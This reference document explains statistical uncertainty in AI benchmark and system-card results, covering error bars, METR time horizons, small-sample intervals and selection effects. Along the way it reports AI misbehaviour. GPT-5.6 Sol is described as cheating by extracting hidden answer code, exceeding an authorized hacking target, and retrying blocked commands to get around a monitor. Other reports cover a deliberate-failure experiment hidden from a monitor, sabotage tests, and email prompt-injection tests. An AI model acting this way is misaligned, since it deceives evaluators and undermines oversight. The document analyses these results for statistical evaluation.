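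In tests of programming and computer use, the model works inside a running computer system, whose limits can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares the same Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment. The score was six points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

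Fewer crashes explain only part of the gap. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, but the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Tripling the recommended resources removed most of the crashes without significantly changing the score. Beyond that point, the extra resources in effect made the test easier, because the model could use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

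On SWE-bench, giving the model five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic doesn't give a p-value. If the score was about 80% and a third of the variance came from chance differences between attempts, the increase is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 1.54 points.

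A resource limit applies to the whole run, so its effect doesn't show up as variation between items, and running more items or attempts doesn't reduce it. Anthropic warns that simple binomial intervals already span one to two points and that infrastructure effects add to that uncertainty. Even one to two points is optimistic for Terminal-Bench, where a 95% half-width of two points at a score of 60% would take about 2,300 independent attempts, or 26 per task. If the 89 tasks are a sample of all such tasks, the half-width could be as large as 10.2 points.

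Next to that, a six-point range of hardware effects adds little to the uncertainty of a single score. It matters more when comparing two models on the same tasks, because the luck of which tasks are in the test largely cancels out but a difference in hardware doesn't. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under three points until the setups are documented and matched.

The binomial bar already includes variation between runs on the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that single-run scores could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of these scores was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output least random. For a score of 50% on 500 problems, the binomial standard error is 2.2 points, which covers both this variation and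 the luck of which problems are in the test.

### METR's time horizons

METR's main measure is an estimate of a model's 50% time horizon, not a percentage. The horizon is the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours.

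METR runs the model several times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. An equivalent form of its equation is

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a horizon of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts a success rate of about 75% on two-hour tasks and still 37% on 30-hour ones. Since no task is longer than that, the data say little about where the curve goes next.

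The tasks come in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. To allow for this similarity, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four separate tasks (METR, 2026). METR uses a three-level bootstrap for the interval, redrawing families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for the original version.

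This procedure may make the intervals slightly too wide, because redrawing at every level counts some of the luck twice, as in Indeed's simulation.

An outsider can't predict the width of these intervals from the number of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original 170 tasks with the current 228 and published intervals for several models on both sets. If the number of tasks determined the width, every interval would have narrowed by about 14% on a logarithmic scale. The table shows each interval's upper end divided by its lower end.

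| Model | 170 tasks | Predicted for 228 tasks | Actual for 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The interval for Opus 4.5, the strongest of these models, narrowed far more than predicted. METR had increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and these tasks matter most for a model whose horizon is about five hours. They provide little information about GPT-4, whose horizon is under four minutes.

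Checking whether these intervals overlap is also an unsuitable way to compare models. Kwa and colleagues say the errors are highly correlated between models, because a set of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident in the trend over time than in any single horizon.

### The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.

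Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work, extrapolated from tasks of 30 hours or less. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The standard interval doesn't include 71 hours, so the choice of scoring rule moves the estimate further than the sampling error in that interval.

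The intervals also leave out other uncertainties. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It thinks that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without a few failures on easy tasks, the curve was steeper, which lowered the estimate even though the results were better.

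### Whether outsiders can recompute METR's intervals

Readers can recompute METR's error bars for many models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks its results, links to the analysis code and raw data, and the public files cover both versions of the task set. At least one outsider, Gus Hamilton, has used the data to fit a different curve.

Rerunning the code would confirm METR's arithmetic but not its statistical model. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, and rerunning it on the same data would have reproduced the error. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

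GPT-5.6 Sol's result is harder to check. METR published it in June 2026, but the tracker's list of updates ends in May. The unofficial *Autonomy frontier tracker* notes that headline results can also appear before the data for individual attempts. To recompute the 5-to-40-hour interval, an outsider would need the model's result on every attempt, the human time and family for every task, and a record of which attempts METR counted as cheating.

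## Small samples and scores near 0 or 100 percent

If a model passes all 41 problems in a test, the binomial formula gives its score an error bar of zero width, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1. If it passes 40 of the 41, the half-width is 4.7 points and the bar runs from 92.8% to 102.3%, past the highest possible score. Statisticians have better intervals for such cases, but those intervals don't match the formula, so a checker who knows only the formula would flag a developer for using one. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

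### Where the simple formula breaks down

The formula estimates how much a score could vary by chance, using the observed score in place of the model's true pass rate. This substitution matters little for scores near 50%, but p(1 − p) changes quickly near 0% and 100%. A model with a true pass rate of 95% has a 12% chance of passing all 41 problems, and the formula would then give an error bar of zero.

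The bar runs past 100% when the share of failures is below 1.96²/(n + 1.96²). On any test with at least 14 items, this happens with one, two or three failures, but never with four or more. The bar runs below 0% under the same conditions, with passes in place of failures.

A large test can therefore have the same problem. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute of whether the model would attack outside targets during a simulated hacking exercise. OpenAI reports that when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra still did so in 2 of 500 samples. The formula gives 0.4% plus or minus 0.6 points, which includes negative rates. The Wilson interval, described next, runs from 0.1% to 1.4%.

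### Three intervals that stay within the limits

The Wilson interval contains every true pass rate that is compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each candidate rate would produce. A true rate of 90% on 41 items has a standard error of 4.7 points. An observed score of 97.6% is only 1.6 standard errors away, so 90% belongs in the interval. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and the limits are

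(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of scoring as high as it did or higher, and its upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of scoring as low as it did or lower. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

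The third method is Bayesian. It first treats every true pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S passes in n attempts, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. The middle 95% of that distribution is the credible interval. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it.

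| Method | 40 of 41 passed | 41 of 41 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula | 92.8% to 102.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 87.4% to 99.6% | 91.4% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 87.1% to 99.9% | 91.4% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 87.4% to 99.4% | 91.6% to 99.9% |

The first column probably applies to Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is consistent with solving 40 of 41 problems. OpenAI writes that Astra "saturates" the test. That score leaves little room for improvement on these problems, but it is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 87% on problems of this kind.

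Claude Fable 5.1's score is consistent with solving 36 of 41 problems, and Claude Opus 5's with solving 30. If all three models attempted the same problems once, Astra's four-problem lead over Fable 5.1 is too small to be significant under McNemar's test. Its ten-problem lead over Opus 5 is significant, with p = .006 if Opus 5 solved the one problem Astra missed and p = .002 if it didn't.

### Trying each interval before flagging a bar

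For a small test or an extreme score, a checker should compare each end of the bar separately instead of halving its length. The Wilson interval for a score of 40 out of 41 extends 10.2 percentage points below the score and only 2.0 above it. A lopsided bar is a good sign that the developer didn't use the simple formula.

Halving the interval's length would also mislead a checker who relies on the width ratio. Half the length of this Wilson interval is 6.1 points, or 1.29 times the half-width from the formula. That ratio is above the permitted range and close to the 1.31 expected from a 99% interval, so the checker might conclude that the developer had chosen a higher confidence level or left out some items. Near 50%, the Wilson interval is instead slightly narrower than the simple one, by about 4% for 20 of 41.

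The checker should therefore calculate all four intervals from the number of passes and the number of items, allow for rounding or for the error in reading a chart, and record a mismatch only if none of them fits. For 40 of 41, the ends of the Wilson and Beta intervals are within 0.2 points of each other, so the checker can't tell them apart on a chart, but either is acceptable. The checker can tell both from a simple bar that the developer cut off at 100%. That bar would also be lopsided, but its lower end would be at 92.8% instead of 87%.

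A bar at a score of exactly zero is especially informative. The formula and the ordinary bootstrap both give it no height, so any visible bar must come from another method. If the developer used a Wilson interval, the height also reveals the sample size:

n = 3.84 × (1/u − 1)

where u is the top of the bar as a proportion. In one experiment in the Astra card, OpenAI told the model to fail software tasks on purpose and to hide this from a monitoring program that could read only its written reasoning. The program caught none of the deliberate failures. OpenAI labels the error bars in that chart as 95% Wilson intervals and gives the number of tasks (50, with three samples each), but the relevant n is the number of deliberate failures. A bar that reached 7.1% would mean there were 50 of them.

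### How often the simple interval misses

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how much these problems matter in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using a bell curve for averages over many items. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Then they calculated several kinds of interval for each of the 80,000 tests and counted how many of each kind contained the true rate.

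With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals from the simple formula contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. A multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96 would normally give that coverage. Coverage for bootstrap intervals was also well short of 95%, even with 10,000 redraws each. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta intervals was close to 95% at every sample size.

The results for smaller tests are in charts, but the simple formula's coverage can be calculated exactly when all true rates are equally likely. It is about 50% with 3 items, 77% with 10 and 87% with 30. Much of the shortfall comes from scores of 0% and 100%, where the formula gives an interval of zero width. Under this assumption all scores are equally likely too, so a three-item test, which has four possible scores, produces one of these two half the time.

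The 92.5% also averages over easy and hard cases. On 100 items, the simple interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time when that rate is 50%, about 87% of the time when it is 98%, and only 63% of the time when it is 99%. At a true rate of 99%, more than a third of tests have no failures. An error bar on 100 items is therefore nearly right for a middling score but can be badly wrong for a score of 98 or 99%, even if it matches the formula exactly.

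This experiment favours the Beta interval because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Beta method assumes, which guarantees it 95% coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues also tried distributions in which models tended to do well or badly, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the simple ones and often did better, especially on small tests. The Wilson interval makes no assumption about how the true rates are distributed, so its good results are harder to attribute to the experiment's design.

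To simulate related items, they gave each cluster its own pass rate, scattered around the model's overall rate. On small sets, only a Bayesian method that estimates how much the clusters differ reached the intended coverage. The plain formula and Miller's clustered standard error did not. Here too, the simulated data came from the statistical model that the Bayesian method assumes. Even so, the clustered formula's failure shows that a developer can correctly allow for clusters and still get an error bar that is too narrow.

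The simple intervals also failed for differences between two models and for F1 scores, which combine two measures of how well a model classifies items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta intervals for one model on unrelated items, and Bayesian methods for comparisons, clustered items and scores that aren't simple averages. They decline to name a sample size above which the simple formula is safe, because that depends on the test. They argue that even if the simple formula is usually good enough, the alternatives are about as easy to calculate and no worse on large tests. For a score of 80% on 500 items, the simple and Wilson intervals differ by about 0.2 percentage points at each end.

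### Software that picks the interval

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) introduced evalstats, a free program that chooses an interval based on the data type and sample size. Arawjo based its choices on simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. Like Bowyer and colleagues, he warns against bootstrap intervals for tests this small. He also considers the simple binomial interval unrealistic for the small, custom tests that many developers now use.

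Arawjo designed the program to be slightly cautious, so that its 95% intervals would contain the true value at least 95% of the time. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. He chose this cutoff by judgment and describes it as only loosely informed by the simulations.

The two papers disagree about how to compare two models on the same small set of pass-or-fail items. Arawjo found that an existing Bayesian method for this deteriorates above about 125 items. The paired method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend matches this description. It draws 10,000 guesses at the true rates and weights them by how well they fit the results. With more items, fewer guesses fit well, which may explain the deterioration. A developer could therefore follow published advice and still report a poor interval on a medium-sized test.

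Arawjo's other main finding is that significance tests on raw scores from judge models produce too many false positives. For numeric scores, the risk is greatest when the judge and human graders agree almost perfectly. His program corrects for this with a sample of human grades, but an outsider who has only the published score can't make this correction.

If a test is pass-or-fail with one attempt per item, though, a checker can rebuild the data from the counts (for example, 40 ones and one zero) and run evalstats on it.

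### Zero observed failures

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" in a new test, compared with 0% for Astra. The test uses some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A model succeeds by capturing a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI placed a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where it was easier to reach but off limits, and ran both models without the safeguards used in the public product.

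Neither the announcement nor the text of the system card gives the number of trials. Without it, 0% could mean many things. If a model never misbehaves in n independent trials, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for its true rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 20.6% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 400 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

When a score is 0%, a common shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n, or 3% for 100 trials. This is lower than the upper limit of an exact two-sided 95% interval because the rule places the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

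Other percentages in the card imply a minimum number of trials. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra captured the authorized flag in 1.3% of cases. The unrounded figure must be between 1.25% and 1.35%, which takes at least 75 trials. With 75 independent trials, the upper limit for Astra's rate of attacks on the forbidden target would be 4.8%. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases in this test, which requires at least 400 cases. If OpenAI also checked all of those cases for attacks, the upper limit falls to 0.9%.

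However, the attempts may not be independent. If 400 attempts consist of eight at each of 50 problems, the upper limit could be from 0.9% to 7.1%, depending on how similar the model's results are across attempts at the same problem. The usual correction for clusters doesn't help, because if every score is zero, there is no variation from which to estimate that similarity.

The difference between the models would be clear even with only 50 trials each, since a rate of 48% would have a Wilson interval from 35% to 61%, far above Astra's upper limit. It is less certain whether Astra's true rate is zero or merely low, which matters for a model that millions of people use. No interval can account for differences between the test and real-world use, either. OpenAI warns in the card that a zero observed rate "does not establish" that the model would respect every boundary in the real world, since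 the test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult hacking tasks.

A second comparison in the same announcement is much weaker. On OpenAI's "internal circumvention benchmark", Sol scored 0.29% and Astra 0.00%. A single failure in 339 to 350 attempts would produce Sol's score, and no smaller sample could. If Astra had as many attempts, the upper limit of its error bar would be about 1.1%, well above Sol's score. If both models had the same number of attempts, a significant difference would require at least six failures by Sol and none by Astra, the same threshold as in McNemar's test. At Sol's failure rate, six failures would take more than 2,000 attempts per model.

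This benchmark seems to be the test in the card where OpenAI records how a model reacts when a second model blocks its unsafe command. Sol exploited gaps in the blocking system in 0.3% of cases. It tried to get around the block in some way in 5% of attempts, usually by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried to. The comparison using the 5% rate is more convincing because it includes many more failures.

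### Choosing what to count

Other zeros in the card come with a sample size, but sometimes the sample can be counted in more than one way. OpenAI tested agents called dots, built on Astra, by sending them malicious emails. In one test, each of 100 runs included 166 such emails, and none of the attacks succeeded. In another, an attacking model refined its emails step by step in 100 chains, and all 2,638 attempts failed. The table gives upper limits for these and other zero results.

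| Result with no failures | Unit | Number | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails in bulk | Runs | 100 | 3.6% |
| Malicious emails in bulk | Emails | 16,600 | 0.02% |
| Emails refined step by step | Chains | 100 | 3.6% |
| Emails refined step by step | Attempts | 2,638 | 0.14% |
| Misleading notifications | Tasks | 151 | 2.4% |
| False data labels, control condition | Runs | 20,000 | 0.02% |
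| Most severe kind of misaligned behaviour | Tasks | 54,218 | 0.007% |

The limit for runs, 3.6%, is on the chance that at least one malicious email succeeds when an agent receives 166 of them. The limit for emails is on the chance that a single email succeeds, and it is valid only if the emails are independent. They probably aren't, because they all came from one attacking model.

OpenAI prints the result for misleading notifications as "0.00%". The two decimals suggest more precision than 151 tasks can provide, since a single failure would have made the rate 0.66%.

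### A trial with eight to ten people per group

Human trials have the smallest samples in these reports. Anthropic ran one for its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, testing whether its models would help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, lists no other trial of this kind among them.

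Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. It doesn't define the ± figures where it reports them, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) repeats the results without defining the figures either.

The upper limit for partial-credit scores applies here, because every participant's score is between 0 and 1. For a group this small, the calculation should divide by n − 1, which gives the following limits:

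| Group | Printed result | Largest possible SE, 8 people | Largest possible SE, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | 16.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 18.2 points | 16.1 points |
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 18.7 points | 16.5 points |

The printed figures could easily be 95% intervals, since even the smallest of these standard errors would allow a 95% half-width of 28 points. They could also be standard errors, since all three are below the limits, or standard deviations of the participants' scores.

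Comparing the spread of scores that each reading implies is more helpful. If ±13% is a 95% interval, individual scores in the control group had a standard deviation of 16 to 21 points, which is quite plausible. The exact figure depends on the group's size and on whether Anthropic used a multiplier of 1.96 or the larger one suited to small samples (2.36 for eight people). If ±13% is one standard error, the standard deviation was 37 to 41 points, so most participants must have scored close to 0 or close to 100%. Anthropic says that every participant's plan contained critical failures. If those failures kept everyone in the Opus 4 group below 80%, that group's standard error could not be 13 points.

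The reading matters because Anthropic judged the models by their "uplift", the average score with the model divided by the control group's average. It considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and 5 or more a significant additional risk. The uplift was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The next table gives rough 95% intervals for these ratios, assuming eight people per group where the calculation depends on group size.

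| Meaning of the ± figure | Opus 4 uplift | Sonnet 4 uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| One standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, the interval includes 2.8 whichever reading of the ± figures is right. Anthropic said the result was close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it applied them. The numbers support that decision. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The trial alone supports that conclusion only if the ± figures are standard deviations, but Anthropic also relied on other tests.

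Much of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because its average is the denominator of both ratios. If the true control average were 20% instead of 25%, the uplifts would be 3.2 and 2.1. A larger control group would have made both estimates more precise.

Anthropic also describes a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory that had eight participants and found no evidence that Claude helped. If four had Claude and four didn't, and each either completed a task or failed, the difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if everyone in one group succeeded and everyone in the other failed (p = .029). Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, so the pilot had almost no chance of detecting a benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that the pilot was very small and is co-sponsoring a larger study.

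## Best runs, best snapshots and discarded attempts

Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, all equally good, and each would pass half of all items of a certain kind. The developer runs each version once on the same 100 items and publishes only the highest score. If the items' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that score will be about 54.7% on average. The binomial formula gives a 95% half-width of 9.8 points for a score of 54.7%, and also for 50%. The published bar therefore passes the check with a width ratio of 1, although its centre is nearly five points too high. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

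The width of an error bar depends on the sample size n and, much more weakly, on the score p. Picking the best result doesn't change n, and it rarely moves p enough to change p(1 − p) noticeably. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures the upward bias that this selection causes in the scores of models tuned on a benchmark, and reports that adding a Wald interval (the ordinary binomial kind) to the best score does not change that bias.

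In the example, the bar still contains the true rate about 90% of the time, compared with the intended 95%. But when it misses, it is nearly always too high, whereas a valid bar misses about equally often in each direction.

### How much the best of several gains

When equally good versions take the same test, the choice of items helps or hurts all of them equally. Only luck in the attempts can separate them. By the variance split used earlier for attempt resampling, the standard error of that luck is √(A/(nK)), where A is the average of x(1 − x) over the items' pass rates x. The expected gain from publishing the best of m versions is

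gain = e(m) × √(A/(nK))

where e(m) is the average highest value among m random draws from a standard bell curve. With evenly spread pass rates, A is 1/6, so the standard error for one attempt at each of 100 items is 4.1 points.

| Versions tested | e(m) | Gain on 100 items | Gain on 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
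| 10 | 1.54 | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8.2 points | 2.6 points |

If one version is clearly better than the others, it will usually score highest on merit, and the gain from luck will be small. The table applies when the developer is choosing between nearly equal versions.

If the versions differ in what they are good at, the choice of items can also raise the best score, because a test may happen to suit one of them. The gain is then roughly e(m) × SE × √(1 − r), where SE is the full standard error of one score and r is the correlation between the versions' scores. Trying many versions therefore raises the best score less when the versions are more alike.

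Outsiders seldom know r or m. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite earlier research finding that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a platform that pits models against each other, then released the best. Because outsiders can't see the losing versions, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead no longer holds up. In their scenarios, a lead chosen from 27 related versions must clear the same threshold as one chosen from 5 to 19 independent versions.

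The similarity between versions is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen compared five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on two tests, MMLU with 14,042 items and the mathematics test GSM8K with 1,319. Across all items, the versions' results had a correlation of about 0.90. But the leaderboard gives the two tests equal weight. GSM8K contributes 91% of the variance in the resulting average, and the correlation for that average was only 0.46. By the formula above, the gain from selection is 2.3 times as large at 0.46 as at 0.90.

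In their audit of an older leaderboard, only three of 394 claims that one model beats the next one down were statistically significant, even before any allowance for selection. Ordinary sampling error is reason enough to doubt the other 391 leads.

Leaderboards involve selection even if every developer submits only one model, because the top model is there partly through luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this effect by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks and re-ranking all the models. They measure how far the winner's score on each smaller set exceeds its score on the full set, then scale the excess to the size of the full test. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 programming tasks, this correction lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The binomial half-width is 3.6 points at either score.

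The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues tested the adjustment by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. It reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They assume that the tasks are independent draws from one population. This is doubtful for SWE-bench, but they found that other assumptions gave broadly similar adjustments.

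The bias grows when a program selects repeatedly on a small test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines automated loops that generate candidates, score them and build on the winners. After 19 generations, the gain on the items used for selection exceeded the gain on 300 held-out items by 10.8 points when the loop selected on 16 items, 6.1 points on 64 and 1.8 points on 256.

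### The highest score across snapshots

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "the highest score across the snapshots" for each of its automated chemical and biological tests. It also ran these tests on a version without harmlessness safeguards. Its aim was to estimate the model's maximum capability. Scores elsewhere in the card come from the final snapshot unless stated otherwise, so a reader has to treat the chemical and biological scores differently.

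Publishing the highest score is the cautious choice for a dangerous capability. An inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the likely mistake is an unnecessary safeguard. On a safety test, the highest score would make the model look safer than it is, so the cautious choice would be to publish the lowest. Suppose five equally safe snapshots each refuse 90% of 400 harmful requests on average, and a third of the variance in their scores comes from luck in the attempts. The best of them would score about 91%, which makes the failure rate look a tenth lower than it is.

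One Opus 5 result is so close to a threshold that snapshot selection could have pushed it over. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on its long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. If luck in choosing the snapshot added as little as 0.003 to the lower score, the chosen snapshot's true score would be below the threshold. The difference had no practical effect, because Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help with known biological weapons and applied the corresponding protections.

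Selection makes comparisons between models less reliable than comparisons with thresholds. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 0.56 for Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic selected both scores in the same way from a similar number of snapshots, the gains from selection cancel out. But if it had chosen the best of five equally capable snapshots for Opus 5 and tested only one for Mythos 5, selection would account for about 1.9 of the three points. This estimate assumes one run per snapshot and as much variation between runs as SecureBio found on this test. Anthropic didn't rely on the scores alone, and judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology on other evidence.

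Changes in the number of snapshots can also distort a trend. On a test of 100 items with evenly spread pass rates, the best of ten equally good snapshots scores about 2.8 points more than the best of three. A developer that saved more snapshots with each new model would seem to be making progress even if the models were equally good.

In an appendix to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reports each model's highest score from up to five attempts at sabotaging another AI system. On average o3 scored 0.58, o4-mini 0.17 and o3-mini 0.05. Apollo describes its assessment as a conservative lower bound on the models' true capabilities. That is reasonable for the best a model can do, but the highest of five attempts usually overstates what the model does on a typical attempt. Some models also had fewer attempts, in some cases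 only one, which puts them at a disadvantage, and Apollo doesn't specify which models these were.

Other charts and tables report the higher of only two results. One chart in OpenAI's o1 card shows the higher of the model's success rates before and after safety training, according to a footnote. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's table reports the maximum score on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein. The released model scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35, both well below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI gives both scores in the text, so readers can see how much the selection changed the result.

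OpenAI's announcement of Astra also gives each model's best score across its effort settings. If four settings all had a true success rate of about 90% on the 41 private FrontierMath problems, and a third of the variance in their scores came from variation between attempts, picking the best score would add about 2.8 points on average, or roughly one problem.

A developer can keep luck in the first run's attempts out of the published score by running the winning snapshot again and reporting the new result instead. The first run would still affect which snapshot was chosen.

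### Attempts left out of the average

A developer can also raise a score by leaving failed attempts out of the average. OpenAI's o1 card of December 2024 describes such a rule for SWE-bench Verified, where the answer to each problem is a patch (a change to a program's code). OpenAI gave the model five tries per problem and averaged only the tries that produced a valid (non-empty) patch. If no try did, the problem counted as unsolved.

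Suppose a model produces two valid patches in five tries and one of those patches works. Under this rule, which counts only valid patches, the problem scores 50%. It would score 20% if all five tries counted.

The effect on the whole test depends on how often the patches were valid, which OpenAI doesn't report. If 90% were valid on every problem, o1's reported 40.9% would correspond to about 36.8% of all tries. The widest possible half-width on 500 problems is 4.3 points for the reported score and 4.2 for the lower one, so the error bar's width would not reveal the four-point difference.

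Counting only tries that produce a valid patch favours models that often fail to write one. If two models each solve 36% of problems per try, but one always writes a valid patch and the other does so 80% of the time, they score 36% and 45%. The rule can also affect which of two models with similar scores ranks higher. OpenAI reports 41.3% for o1-preview, an earlier version, and 40.9% for o1. If 90% of o1-preview's patches and 91% of o1's were valid, both models solved about 37% of all tries.

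One argument for the rule is that an empty patch may be a failure of the outside software OpenAI used to let o1 edit code, since the model couldn't do so directly. Another is that a programmer who got an empty patch would notice and try again, so the score describes what that programmer could expect from the first non-empty patch. But most readers would take "pass@1" to mean the model's success rate per try, which this score doesn't measure.

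OpenAI changed the practice soon afterwards. For o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, it used its own code-editing software and averaged four tries per problem, with no filter for valid patches. OpenAI notes that errors no longer affected the results significantly, "unlike Agentless", the software it had used before. The scores for older models in the same comparison still followed the old rule, so part of the gap between o1 and o3 could come from the change. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 again describes an average over four tries at each of 477 problems and doesn't mention a filter.

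Refusals raise a similar question in newer reports, since a model that declines to answer a question about laboratory work may or may not know the answer. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives two scores for the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, 48.44% as measured and 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. SecureBio's scores in the same card exclude refused questions. Applying all three rules to the same answers shows how much the score depends on the rule.

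| Treatment of refusals | Score | Widest 95% half-width for unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 48.4% | 7.8 points |
| Leave them out | 57.0% | 8.4 points |
| Count them as successes | 63.5% | 7.6 points |

The scores differ by 15 points, but their half-widths differ by less than one point. The interval in the middle row is slightly wider because leaving out the refusals reduces the sample to the equivalent of about 133 questions. All three scores are above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, so the choice of score did not change the conclusion. Publishing both the raw and the adjusted score is better because readers can then work out the third.

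Some corrections of this kind don't raise the score. In its BrowseComp correction, Anthropic marked answers wrong or reran the questions instead of dropping them.

### Twelve attempts out of sixteen

For hacking challenges, OpenAI usually reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. OpenAI writes in the o3 card that it ran each challenge 16 times, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). The result depends on what "best set" means.

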